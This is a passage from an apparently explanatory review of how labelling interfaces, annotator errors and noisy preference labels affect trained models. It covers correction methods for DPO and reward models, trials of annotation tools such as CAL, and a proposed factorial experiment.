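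The final column shows accuracy when GPT-4 is counted as one more annotator. GPT-4 alone scored 83.6% in September 2023. Adding its labels to those from the advanced interface raised accuracy to 87.5%, but no combination with the basic interface beat GPT-4 alone. The workers helped because they and GPT-4 were good at different categories. With the best method, workers using the advanced interface identified 85% of the segments that reported findings, compared with 78% for GPT-4, which was better at most of the other categories. Accuracy generally fell as the researchers added more workers.

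These results favor the advanced interface but don't establish that its features caused the gain. Different people used the two interfaces, and the features were tested only together. The expert whose labels served as the answer key had also worked in the advanced interface, so any habits people picked up from it could appear in both her labels and the workers'. The figures of 81.5% and 87.5% are the best of many combinations, and the researchers needed the expert's labels to identify them. An ordinary project with few gold items might choose a worse method.

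### Room to compare images

Layout can also help annotators by letting them compare items before they decide. For *Spatial Labeling*, Chang, Lee and Igarashi (2021) built an open workspace where annotators could drag photographs of dogs into groups and place possible breed names beside them. An annotator unsure between two breeds could set a photograph aside, collect photographs of similar dogs and look for a feature that separated the breeds, such as the ears. The ordinary screen showed one photograph at a time next to a list of breeds.

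Sixteen people with no special knowledge of dogs labelled 50 photographs with the workspace and 50 without it, using different photographs and breeds each time. They chose the wrong breed for 37.6% of the photographs with the workspace and 43.5% without it. The average time rose from 16 minutes 47 seconds without the workspace to 17 minutes 55 seconds with it, but the difference was not statistically significant. The workspace clearly helped only with moderately difficult breeds, where the error rate fell from 49.9% to 40.2%. For the hardest breeds, it barely changed, from 64.1% to 63.0%.

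The participants were also more confident with the workspace, where they were sure of 60% of their labels, compared with 47% on the ordinary screen. Among the labels they were sure of, 22% were wrong with the workspace and 19% on the ordinary screen. Confident mistakes therefore rose from roughly 9 to 13 per 100 photographs, even though the total number of mistakes fell. A project that sends only uncertain labels to an expert would miss more errors with the workspace.

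With only 16 participants, the overall improvement only just reached statistical significance. Chang and colleagues also couldn't tell whether people had learned to distinguish the breeds or had been more careful, because the instructions told participants to arrange all the photographs before labelling any. Eleven participants preferred the ordinary screen, mostly because it was simpler, so choosing a screen by annotators' preference would have meant choosing the less accurate one.

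A larger trial gives better evidence that changing an image-labelling screen can improve labels. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 120 people reviewed boxes that software had drawn around objects in the driving dataset KITTI. Participants who also saw where the software was unsure of a box's position produced boxes that were about 0.4 standard deviations more accurate, a modest but statistically significant improvement. The aid directs attention to places that may need correcting, so it only works where software has already proposed an answer.

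### Usability faults in published studies

Researchers often design labelling screens quickly, and some of the resulting faults could easily produce wrong labels. Calò, Penkert and Mahamood (2025), in *Lessons from a User Experience Evaluation of NLP Interfaces*, asked three usability professionals to assess four screens from published studies in which people had judged computer-generated text. The professionals scored each screen on seven principles from an international standard, such as being easy to learn and helping users avoid errors, using a scale of 0 (not met), 1 (partly met) and 2 (fully met). The four screens averaged 1.19, 0.95, 0.43 and 0.29.

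Some faults could affect the recorded answer directly. One screen had a slider with a misleading default value, so an annotator who never touched it could submit a rating they hadn't chosen. Another didn't let people clear an answer. On a third, the description of each answer box disappeared once the annotator typed in it, and some screens gave no way back to the instructions. The way people select text can also matter. Calò and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which people marked the words that justified a label, and selected significantly more words if they could drag across several at once.

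Their recommendations include marking compulsory questions, checking entries for errors, explaining terms and showing progress. Eckman and colleagues add that definitions should stay visible on the screen instead of being placed behind a link or in hover text.

The usability scores are rough because the three professionals agreed only weakly (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.34) and marked two screens down for lacking a submit button, which was missing only because of how the researchers had hosted them. The review also did not measure whether the faults had led to wrong labels. Calò and colleagues plan to redesign one of the screens and repeat its evaluation with both versions, which would show whether fixing such faults changes the labels.

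## What wrong labels do to a trained model

Wrong labels do the least harm when they are random. A model trained on many examples can still find the right pattern, because random mistakes partly cancel out. Systematic mistakes don't cancel out, and the model learns them as part of the task. Most methods for correcting labels after collection assume random mistakes, but misread guidelines, missing context and screen layout tend to produce systematic ones.

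### Random, systematic and item-dependent errors

Suppose the software company's training data contains 1,000 sarcastic complaints, and annotators click the wrong button on a random 10% of them. The model then receives 900 labeled "complaint" and 100 labeled "not a complaint". No pattern distinguishes the 100 mislabeled messages from the other 900, so the model's best prediction for a new sarcastic complaint is "complaint", with a probability of 90%. Random errors like these make the model less confident than it should be, but its answer is still right.

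If the annotators take sarcasm at face value, they label all 1,000 messages "not a complaint". This error is systematic, so the model learns to label sarcastic thanks the same way. Another 10,000 messages labelled by the same annotators would only reinforce the error. If these annotators also labelled the test set, the model's wrong answers would count as correct.

Many errors fall between these extremes, because annotators mislabel some items more often than others. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, describe this item-dependent noise with a separate error probability, ρ(x), for each item x. Training minimises a loss, a number that grows as the model's prediction moves away from the recorded label. For a single item, the average loss is:

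average loss = (1 − ρ(x)) × loss for the right label + ρ(x) × loss for the wrong label

The error probability ρ(x) might be 2% for a message that demands a refund and 40% for a mild complaint about a new menu. Training moves the model towards the right label as long as ρ(x) is below 50%, and towards the wrong label when it is above 50%.

In preference data, annotators are more likely to pick the worse answer when the two seem close in quality. Such a mistake often matters little because the answers are almost equally good. It matters a great deal when the answers seem close only because one contains a factual error that most annotators miss.

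### What a swapped pair does to the loss

In a swapped pair, the record lists the worse answer as "chosen" and the better one as "rejected". A reward model usually trains on this loss:

L(chosen, rejected) = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Here r is the model's score, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) converts the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that the first is preferred. If the model already scores the better answer 2 points higher, a correct label has a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.13, while a swapped label has a probability of 0.12 and a loss of 2.13.

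The strength of the adjustment is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the recorded choice, so it is 0.12 for the correct label and 0.88 for the swapped one. A swapped pair therefore moves the two scores together about seven times as strongly as a correct pair moves them apart, and this imbalance grows as the model improves.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. Its loss has the same form, but the score measures how much training has changed the probability that the language model produces an answer:

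score = β × log(current probability / probability before preference training)

The constant β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. If β is 0.5 and training has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one, the difference in score is 0.5 × log 4 = 0.69, which implies a two-thirds chance that an annotator prefers the chosen answer. Training on a swapped pair raises the probability of the worse answer relative to the better one, directly in the model people will use.

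Randomly swapping fewer than half the labels shrinks the gap between two answers' scores without reversing it. If everyone prefers answer A but 20% of the labels are swapped, the best-fitting model gives A an 80% chance of being preferred, a lead of 1.39 points. At 40%, the lead falls to 0.41 points. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this in a simulation with one pair of answers. In a small dataset, chance can easily erase such a small lead.

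### A correction for random swaps

If a developer knows the share of swapped pairs, e, a different loss can cancel their average effect. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proposed this one for values of e below 0.5:

corrected loss = [(1 − e) L(chosen, rejected) − e L(rejected, chosen)] / (1 − 2e)

To see why it works, let C be the ordinary loss for a pair in its true order and R the loss for the same pair in reverse. The record shows the true order with probability 1 − e and the reverse with probability e, so the average corrected loss is:

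(1 − e) × [(1 − e)C − eR] / (1 − 2e) + e × [(1 − e)R − eC] / (1 − 2e)

= [(1 − e)² − e²] × C / (1 − 2e) = C

The terms with R cancel, and (1 − e)² − e² equals 1 − 2e. For the pair with a 2-point lead and a swap rate of 20%, the corrected loss is −0.54 when the label is right and 2.79 when it is swapped. The average is 0.8 × (−0.54) + 0.2 × 2.79 = 0.13, the same as the loss for a clean label.

The correction makes individual losses more extreme, so more data is needed for a stable average. In a simplified model, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues calculate that training needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many pairs as it would with clean labels, where e is the swap rate. That is 1.6 times as many at a swap rate of 10%, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%. By this estimate, an interface that halved the swap rate from 20% to 10% would reduce the pairs needed by 44%.

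An older technique, label smoothing, adds the reversed loss instead of subtracting it: (1 − e) L(chosen, rejected) + e L(rejected, chosen). This makes the model less confident in every label, but the smoothed loss does not equal the clean loss on average.

### When the correction fails

The cancellation depends on using the right swap rate. If the developer guesses g when the true rate is e, the average becomes:

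[(1 − e − g)C + (e − g)R] / (1 − 2g)

If the guess is too low, part of R remains and keeps pulling the scores together. If the guess is too high, R has a negative weight, and the model becomes far too confident because it can lower its loss without limit by widening the gap between the answers' scores.

The swap rate can't be determined from the labels alone. Suppose 70% of annotators choose answer A. That could mean that everyone prefers A and 30% of the labels were swapped, that 70% prefer A and none were swapped, or that 75% prefer A and 10% were swapped. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues suggest trying several rates and keeping the one that performs best on held-out data, but that requires a trustworthy way to measure performance.

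Correcting for a single error rate across the whole dataset also works badly when noise depends on the item. If half the pairs are clear and half are close, and annotators swap 2% of the clear pairs and 38% of the close ones, the overall rate is 20%. A correction based on that rate is too strong for the clear pairs and too weak for the close ones.

Systematic errors are worse still. For a group of pairs that annotators always get backwards, e is 1. With a guess of 20%, the average loss is then 1.33R − 0.33C, compared with R in ordinary training. The correction therefore pushes the model towards the wrong answers harder than ordinary training does.

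Wang and colleagues propose a loss that needs only an upper limit on the swap rate:

L = −log[(exp(d) + k) / (exp(d) + 1)], where k = g / (1 − g)

Here d is the chosen answer's lead in score, and g is the assumed limit. When the model scores the chosen answer far below the other, this loss barely adjusts the scores, while the ordinary loss makes its largest adjustments. In theory, this loss also works when the noise rate varies by item, as long as g is below 50% and at least as high as the worst item's noise rate.

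The proof assumes that everyone would choose the same answer if no one made errors. With g set at 40%, the method would train the model on a real 70–30 split of opinion as if the choice were unanimous. It tolerates errors partly by erasing disagreement that a project might want to keep.

### Experiments with up to 40% of pairs swapped

In 2024, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested their correction on GPT-2 large, a small language model trained to complete film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier picked the better completion in each of 10,000 training pairs and later scored the trained model's reviews from 0 to 1. With clean labels, DPO averaged 0.99. With the labels swapped in 40% of pairs, DPO fell to 0.88 and label smoothing to 0.83, while the corrected loss stayed at 0.99. These conditions were ideal for the correction, because the researchers swapped labels at random and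 had removed pairs whose completions had similar scores.

Wang and colleagues ran a harder test in 2026 with real human preferences. They used the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of choices between chatbot answers, and swapped the preferred and rejected answers in an extra 0%, 20% or 40% of the pairs. The table shows how often GPT-5 preferred the result to an answer from the starting model, Llama-3.2-3B, so 50% means no improvement. The reward models chose the best of 20 answers from the starting model.

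| Training method | No added swaps | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| DPO with the 2024 correction | 88.0% | 89.3% | 84.4% |
| DPO with Wang and colleagues' loss | 90.8% | 90.4% | 85.6% |
| Ordinary reward model | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% |
| Reward model with the 2024 correction | 79.9% | 78.3% | 72.4% |
| Reward model with Wang and colleagues' loss | 81.4% | 78.9% | 72.6% |

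Ordinary DPO lost 5 points with the first 20% of swaps and nearly 11 more with the next 20%. Both corrections prevented most of this loss. They helped reward models much less, and the smaller Qwen-3-1.7B did even worse. With 40% added swaps, the answers its ordinary reward model picked won only 43.9% of the time, so using the reward model was worse than taking the starting model's default answer.

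The losses from ordinary DPO are smaller than some earlier work suggested. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 finding by Gao, Alon and Metzler that adding 10 points of noise can lower win rates by tens of points. The damage evidently varies a good deal between tasks and models.

These results are also somewhat favourable to the corrections because Wang and colleagues searched for the best settings for every method, including the assumed swap rate, and an ordinary project might choose worse ones. They added no swaps to UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by a language model, so its only errors were those already there. On this dataset, the 2024 correction raised the reward model's win rate from 54.3% to 63.9% for Qwen-3-8B but lowered it from 68.9% to 63.6% for Llama-3.1-8B.

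### Using the model to find doubtful labels

Other methods try to judge each label separately. Pan and colleagues developed SelectiveRM, which compares each item's label with the model's scores for similar items and leaves out the labels that fit worst. The share it leaves out equals the estimated error rate. They tested it by reversing 20% of the training labels in HelpSteer, a collection of human ratings of chatbot answers. SelectiveRM reduced the model's mean squared error from 0.083 with ordinary training to 0.063.

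The paper's main motivation is item-dependent noise, but its experiment does not test this directly. The researchers reversed "high" and "low" labels at fixed rates, so a close case was no more likely to be mislabeled than a clear one with the same label.

Cao and colleagues also estimate how reliable each annotator is, much as Dawid and Skene's method does, but use the model's predictions where that method uses other annotators' labels. If p is the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice and q is the annotator's estimated reliability, the probability that the label is correct is:

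pq / [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)]

If the model gives a label a 20% probability of being correct, the method raises that estimate to 69% when the annotator is 90% reliable and to 27% when the annotator is 60% reliable. The training loss weights the order the annotator recorded by this new estimate and the reverse order by the remainder. Adding the method to four existing training methods raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chatbot answers, by up to 7 percentage points.

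In some pairs, neither answer may be better. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) therefore sorts pairs into correct, swapped and tied, with weights for uncertain cases. If the model clearly favours the "rejected" answer, the method trains more on the reverse order, and if the model favours neither, it discourages a large gap between them. Across 57 combinations of model, dataset and test, answers from models trained with this method beat those from ordinary DPO 60.5% of the time on average, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method. The gain was uneven, and with the smallest model the method did worse than ordinary DPO on two of seven tests.

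All three methods rely on a model that has learned from the labels being checked. They work when most labels follow the correct pattern and a wrong label breaks it. As with Dawid and Skene's method, if most annotators share a misunderstanding, the few correct labels look suspicious. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail when errors resemble patterns in clean data.

### Reversing suspect labels in RLTHF

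A language model's errors are a more realistic test than random swaps, because they are likely to cluster in difficult items. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label pairs from HH-RLHF and TL;DR, a set of summaries of online posts. A reward model trained only on GPT-4o's labels matched the human choice in 74.7% of HH-RLHF test pairs.

RLTHF then improves the labels in several rounds:

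1. A reward model trains on the current labels and calculates how far the chosen answer leads the rejected one in each pair.
2. The program ranks the pairs by this lead. It reverses the labels at the very bottom, where the "chosen" answer scores far below the other.
3. People label some of the pairs just above these, where the model is less sure.
4. The next reward model trains on the human labels, repeated to give them more weight, and on the pairs with the largest leads.

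Agreement with human choices rose from 74.7% to 89.6% on HH-RLHF when humans labeled 6% of the data, and from 78.8% to 88.0% on TL;DR when they labeled 7%. The same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs helped far less. On HH-RLHF, the gain per label was about one sixteenth as large.

To find out which parts of the procedure mattered, Xu and colleagues removed some of them:

| Version | HH-RLHF after five rounds | TL;DR after five rounds |
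|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Human labels, but no extra weight and no removal of doubtful pairs | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Full procedure | 87.7% | 83.7% |

The version without human labels presumably still reversed GPT-4o's most suspicious labels but gained less than 1 percentage point, so automatic reversal seems to add little by itself. It can fix a label that conflicts with GPT-4o's usual choices, but when GPT-4o makes the same mistake repeatedly, the reward model learns the mistake and scores the wrong answer clearly higher. People had to supply the missing information, and the procedure had to give their few labels enough weight to make a difference.

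Xu and colleagues also used RLTHF's improved labels for DPO. On HH-RLHF, the resulting model's answers beat the starting model's 58.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% for a model trained on GPT-4o's labels and 55.7% for one trained entirely on human labels. They suggest that RLTHF did better than full human labeling because it filtered out some human errors. That is plausible, but another language model judged the answers and may have shared some of GPT-4o's preferences.

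### Estimates of noise in public preference datasets

Papers on noisy preferences often state that 20% to 40% of labels are wrong. Wang and colleagues and Cao and colleagues both take this range from the 2024 work by Gao, Alon and Metzler. In 2026 Pan and colleagues published separate estimates for five datasets:

| Dataset | Source of labels | Samples | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 118,251 | 1.4% |
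| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

Pan and colleagues made these estimates by running Cleanlab, an open-source program that flags suspicious labels much as Northcutt and colleagues' algorithm does, and dividing the number of flagged samples by the total. They do not report which model supplied the predictions Cleanlab requires or whether anyone inspected the flagged samples. In Northcutt and colleagues' audit, only about half of the flagged labels were wrong.

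The high figure for HH-RLHF may result largely from how the researchers prepared the data. Its training set has 160,800 pairs, and they count exactly twice as many samples, so they apparently treated each answer as a separate item. A model that sees only one answer can't compare it with the other. If a good answer was paired with a better one, "rejected" is the correct label, but the model may predict "chosen" and flag the label as wrong. HelpSteer's annotators rated single answers, so its labels don't depend on an answer the model can't see.

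The RLTHF results give another reason to doubt that 39% of the choices in HH-RLHF are random errors. If they were, no model could match more than about 61% of the recorded choices. The reward model trained only on GPT-4o's labels matched 74.7%. The two projects may have used different parts of the dataset, and the model may share some of the annotators' biases, but the gap is large.

The percentages therefore measure how often the labels disagree with a model. Disagreement can come from annotator errors, but also from weak models, differences of opinion and pairs with no clear winner. A low percentage doesn't prove that the labels are accurate, since the model may have learned a bias that most annotators share. A better estimate of the error rate would require experts to review a random sample of both flagged and unflagged pairs, with "no clear preference" as an option.

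### What correction after collection can replace

Correction can replace some of the repeated labelling that projects use to cancel out random mistakes. DPO with either correction did about as well with 20% added swaps as with no added swaps, so a project with plenty of data may not need three labels for every pair. The project still needs some carefully checked pairs to choose the correction's settings and test the result.

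Adjusting the loss cannot supply a fact that annotators didn't know, restore a message that the screen left out, or determine which reading of a vague rule the managers intended. RLTHF's gains depended on new human labels, which help only if the annotators understand the task.

Some methods of correcting for wrong labels depend on what the labelling software records. Cao and colleagues' method can estimate each annotator's reliability only if the data includes who gave each label. Cho and colleagues' method has to infer ties from the model's behaviour, although annotators could have reported them directly if the interface had included a tie option.

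## A labelling tool with four aids, and its trial

Correcting labels after collection can't supply information that annotators lacked, so some projects try to help annotators while they work. CAL, a web application for labelling conversations, offers four such aids. *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (Henley and Piorkowski, 2024) compared it with a spreadsheet. Participants preferred CAL and found it less demanding, but the paper doesn't report whether they labelled more accurately with it.

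### What went wrong in spreadsheets

Before designing CAL, Henley and Piorkowski observed annotators and found that spreadsheets were their most common tool. In a typical sheet, each row holds a customer's message and a chatbot's reply, and the annotator types "y", "n" or "s" (for "skip") in a column for each question. The guidelines are in another file or on paper. Annotators kept switching to them, especially early in a task, and following them was slow and tedious even for those who made no mistakes.

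Annotators also entered labels that the rules excluded. Some typed "Y" or "N" where the project expected "T" or "F". Others broke rules that linked one label to another, such as an instruction to skip categories 2 and 3 if category 1 was false. Henley and Piorkowski suggest that the annotators had forgotten the rule or hit the wrong key without noticing.

Annotators often scrolled back to their earlier labels to stay consistent. They then had to remember why they had chosen each one, and while scrolling they could change a cell by accident or confuse two labels.

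The paper doesn't report how often any of this happened. In a later study of a different task, *A Frame-Level View and Image-Quality Annotation Tool for Fetal Echocardiography*, Azzam, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked 1,746 files in which heart specialists had typed labels for ultrasound recordings of fetal hearts. They found serious entry errors in 6.2% of the files. In 35 files, for example, the specialists had given the same frames conflicting labels. Typing ranges of frame numbers leaves more room for error than typing "y" or "n", so the rate may be lower when annotators label conversations.

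### One reply, four aids

Suppose the software company uses CAL to check its support chatbot. A customer asks whether she can get her deleted photos back, and the chatbot replies, "Yes, you can restore deleted photos." Annotators judge each reply on relevance, quantity and manner, three of the maxims for cooperative conversation that the philosopher Paul Grice proposed in 1975.

When an annotator clicks on the reply in the transcript, CAL opens a panel with only the categories that apply to it. "Topic change", which concerns only customers' messages, doesn't appear. The annotator chooses "yes" for relevance by clicking a button, so can't type an invalid value. Managers can also set rules that make one choice fill in or disable others. If a fault had produced an empty reply, the annotator could have chosen "not applicable" for relevance, and CAL could have filled in "skip" for the other two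 categories. Since the annotator chose "yes", a rule could disable "skip" instead.

The restriction prevents forbidden combinations, but annotators can still choose either "yes" or "no" for quantity, and one of them is wrong. Automatic filling can also spread a mistake, because an accidental click on "not applicable" would change three labels at once.

Next to each category, CAL displays a definition and examples, which the annotator can hide. The definition of quantity, for example, might be that the reply gives enough information without needless detail. Definitions matter because the names of Grice's maxims are easy to misread. *How do you Converse with an Analytical Chatbot?* (2022) explains the maxim of quality as being truthful, while *Not What, But How* (2026) uses "quality" for whether a reply seems genuine and reliable, and leaves out factual accuracy.

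The annotator still isn't sure about quantity, because the reply answers the question but doesn't explain how to restore the photos. Clicking a "?" button brings up yes/no questions, which CAL shows one at a time. The first might be "Does the reply answer the question?" and the second "Would the customer have to ask again before she could act on it?" After two "yes" answers, CAL selects "no" for quantity and notifies the annotator, who can change the label.

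Managers write these questions and decide which answers lead to which label. If they misjudge what counts as enough information, every annotator who follows the questions will make the same mistake, which would raise agreement while lowering accuracy.

Finally, the annotator can compare the reply with an earlier one. Hovering over "no" for quantity reveals a "View Previous" button, which shows a recent reply that the same annotator labelled "no" for quantity. If the earlier reply was "Prices vary", which also lacked details the customer needed, the annotator keeps the label.

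Such comparisons could help because people's idea of a category often changes as they label, which *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (2014) calls concept evolution. But if the earlier label is wrong, the comparison would encourage the annotator to repeat the error. The earlier item could also shift the annotator's judgement through the contrast effect already described.

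### Ten people and two tools

Henley and Piorkowski recruited ten people through chat groups at a large technology company. Five were software engineers, all ten had used Excel, and only two had labelled data before. Each person worked for 25 minutes in CAL and 25 in Excel, and five started with each tool. They all received a set of PDF guidelines and training on the labels.

The participants labelled conversations between a chatbot and real customers trying to buy a product. They answered "yes" or "no" for quality, quantity and manner (the paper's screenshots show relevance in place of quality) and marked where customers changed the topic. Together they recorded 839 labels, or about 42 per person in each session.

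After each session, participants rated their cognitive load (the mental effort the task required) and answered ten standard questions about the tool's usability. No one reported a higher load with CAL than with the spreadsheet, and all ten participants rated CAL higher on every usability question. The paper's statistical test wrongly assumes that the two sets of ratings came from different people, but the usability result doesn't depend on that test. If each person had been equally likely to favour either tool, all ten would have favoured the same one only about 0.2% of the time.

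The average number of labels differed by less than 2% between the tools. Every participant completed more labels in the second session than in the first, whichever tool came second, so practice apparently mattered more than the tool. The tools might still differ in speed in regular use, because participants knew Excel but had never used CAL, and they had to describe their thoughts aloud as they worked.

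Seven people said they would prefer CAL in future, and three said it depended. Six people praised the guided questions, and several of them said the questions saved them from searching the documentation. Two people found the automatic filling helpful.

Participants rarely used the earlier-label view. One called it "super valuable", but another went back to earlier labels by hand. The button may have been hard to find, since it appears only when the pointer rests on a label. Sessions also lasted just 25 minutes, so participants had few earlier labels to consult.

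The spreadsheet had some advantages. Two participants found it faster for entering labels, and a third thought CAL needed more clicks. CAL has keyboard shortcuts, but the training did not focus on them. The spreadsheet also showed the labels for many messages at once, which made them easier to compare, although five participants complained that it was hard to read. An annotator scanning a column may notice an inconsistency without looking for one, whereas in CAL they have to suspect it first and then open the comparison. Five participants wanted CAL to show the labels for a customer's message and the chatbot's reply together.

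### No measure of accuracy

Henley and Piorkowski did not report how many labels were correct or compare agreement between annotators using the two tools. CAL can calculate Cohen's kappa, but they gave no kappa values from the trial. They also did not report how many invalid labels participants typed into the spreadsheet, although CAL's restrictions are meant to prevent such labels.

Usability ratings are a poor substitute for these measures. *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures* (Hornbæk and Law, 2007) analysed the raw data from 73 studies of computer interfaces and found a correlation of only 0.16 between users' satisfaction and their effectiveness, such as how few errors they made. It also cites an earlier review of 57 studies, in which people preferred the interface they performed better with in about three quarters of cases. A preference for CAL is therefore weak evidence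 that it improves labels.

Some of the preference may also be unrelated to the aids. In *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes* (Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock, 2026), 48 people compared pairs of tools that worked identically but differed in colour or font and were labelled "old" or "new". Up to 77% preferred the one labelled "new". People may also want to please whoever built the tool. In Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues' *"Yours is better!"* (2012), people interviewed in Bangalore were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer a technology they believed the interviewer had developed. Henley and Piorkowski, who designed CAL, acknowledge that participants may have guessed it was theirs.

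Two similar trials did measure accuracy. In *Tools Impact on the Quality of Annotations for Chat Untangling*, Cerezo, Bergel and Bravo-Marquez (2021) asked 12 novices to separate overlapping chat conversations by linking related messages. The novices used both Parlay, a new tool with mouse controls and visible links, and SLATE, an older tool that takes only keyboard commands. Azzam and colleagues had six medical students label ultrasound frames with a spreadsheet and with CAT, a tool that works out frame ranges automatically.

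| | CAL and a spreadsheet | Parlay and SLATE | CAT and a spreadsheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 12 | 6 |
| Speed | Number of labels within 2% | 48.5 and 41.1 minutes (average) | 102.5 and 174.5 minutes (median) |
| Match with expert labels | Not reported | Kappa of 0.67 and 0.61 | 59.0% and 58.3% of frames |

Participants rated Parlay more usable than SLATE, but the difference in kappa between the tools could easily be due to chance. Practice had a clearer effect, raising average kappa from 0.58 in the first session to 0.69 in the second. With CAT, the students labelled 1.68 times as many frames correctly per minute, partly because it fills in some labels by default, but the share of correct labels hardly changed. Both trials were too small to rule out a moderate gain in accuracy. The change with CAT could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about 6 percentage points to a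 gain of 15.

The CAT trial also shows that limiting each cell to valid values isn't enough to prevent errors. The students' spreadsheets accepted only permitted labels but still contained ten serious errors, such as overlapping ranges and unlabelled frames. CAT prevents these errors, though Azzam and colleagues point out that it can't prevent a label that is valid but medically wrong.

### An experiment to separate the aids

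Henley and Piorkowski tested all four aids together, so even if they had found that CAL improved accuracy, they couldn't have said which aid was responsible. CAL also replaced typing with clicking and spreadsheet cells with a chat layout, and participants praised both changes. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* (Watkins and Newbold, 2020) describes the same problem in trials of therapies with several components. One component may have helped even when the package made no difference. In CAL, for example, the guided questions might have prevented errors while the earlier-label view encouraged people to repeat them.

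A factorial experiment could separate these effects by switching each aid on or off independently. Four aids give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 versions of CAL, all with the same buttons and transcript:

| Aid | Version without it | Main result to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted choices | All buttons stay active, and CAL fills in nothing | Forbidden combinations |
| Definitions on screen | The same text in a separate document | Accuracy and time |
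| Guided questions | The same questions in a separate document | Accuracy on unclear replies |
| Earlier item with the same label | Annotators scroll back themselves | Consistency on repeated items |

CAL should display the earlier item automatically in the versions that include it. Otherwise, the trial might find no effect only because people hadn't clicked the button. Experts should label the conversations in advance without using CAL, so that the answer key doesn't favour one version.

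Each annotator should use only one version. In the original trial, people who started with CAL could remember its guidance when they moved to the spreadsheet, which would have narrowed any measured difference between the tools.

Researchers would estimate the effect of guided questions by comparing average accuracy in the eight versions that have them with average accuracy in the eight that don't. They would do the same for the other three aids, so every participant would contribute to all four estimates. *Optimizing cognitive-behavioral therapy for social anxiety disorder*, a plan for a clinical trial, uses this 16-version design to test four parts of a therapy.

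If annotators' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, such an experiment would need 128 people (eight per version) to have about an 80% chance of detecting an aid that raises accuracy by 5 points. Testing the four aids in separate trials, each with the same chance of detecting the effect, would take about 512 people in total. However, 128 people would be too few to show reliably whether the aids affect one another, for example whether guided questions still help once definitions are on the screen. Detecting a 5-point difference of that kind would take about four times as many people.

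*Chat Disentanglement* (Gouravajhala, Vernier and colleagues, 2023) reports a smaller experiment of this type on chat labelling. The experiment compared two ways of separating overlapping conversations, each with and without software that highlighted likely answers. Among computer science PhD students who linked messages, highlighting raised kappa with expert labels from 0.68 to 0.79, but the average time rose from 6 to 10 minutes. Crowd workers showed no significant improvement.

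A test of CAL's aids should therefore use different kinds of annotators, including some who already know the task. Henley and Piorkowski saw people consult the guidelines most at the start, so definitions and guided questions may help beginners much more than experienced staff. Some sessions should also last well over an hour, because participants began to show signs of fatigue after about that long.

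## Restricting the choices to valid labels

CAL disables buttons for labels that the rules exclude. Other tools use menus, compulsory questions, or questions that appear only after certain answers. There is little evidence that restrictions alone make labels more accurate, and some restrictions make mistakes harder to notice.

### Forms of restriction

The simplest restriction is a closed list, shown as buttons or a menu, with only one version of each label. Annotators who type their labels may enter "complaint", "Complaint" and "complant", which a program would treat as three different labels.

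When annotators mark words in a text, the software can extend each selection to whole words. If an annotator drags the mouse across "eleted my phot", the software records "deleted my photos". But if the text is missing a space, as in "photosagain", the annotator can't mark "photos" alone.

A required field prevents omissions by keeping annotators from moving on until they answer, but it also accepts careless answers.

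Rules between labels exclude certain combinations. Suppose the software company also wants to know what each complaint is about. Annotators choose one of three topics for a complaint and "does not apply" for any other message:

| | Lost data | Billing | Design | Does not apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Excluded |
| Not a complaint | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Allowed |

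The two questions have 2 × 4 = 8 possible combinations of answers, and the rule removes four of them. Only one of the remaining four is right for any given message.

A label tree applies such rules by revealing choices step by step, so annotators see the three topics only after they choose "complaint". *Thresh* (2023) presents a tool that builds these screens from a decision tree, including one with 35 categories of grammar correction. Annotators consider fewer choices at a time, but their mistakes accumulate. If they answer each of three questions in a row correctly 95% of the time, they reach the right final label only about 86% of the time.

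### Live checks in a Czech treebank

A treebank is a collection of sentences with their grammatical structure marked. For every word, annotators choose the word it depends on and label the relation between them, for example "subject" or "attribute". In *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2023) tested several annotation aids on Czech newspaper text. The label set had 25 basic labels and three types of suffix that annotators could add in any combination, which makes 25 × 2³ = 200 possible labels. A rule against suffixes on two of the punctuation labels excludes 2 × 7 = 14 of these.

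The software let annotators record any combination but offered nine sets of checks, which they could run after each sentence to find conflicts with the guidelines. One check reported any word that depended on a noun but lacked the label "attribute".

Four annotators worked without aids, with the checks, with a second layer of annotation, and with both. The second layer was an existing manual analysis of the same sentence's meaning, which they could see beside their own work. Under each condition they labelled one text from scratch and corrected a program's suggested labels in another. The eight texts had 1,250 words each, and nobody labelled the same text twice. The table shows the share of words for which both the dependency and the full label were right:

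| Aids | From scratch | With suggested labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| Checks | 93.5% | 95.1% |
| Second layer | 95.2% | 96.1% |
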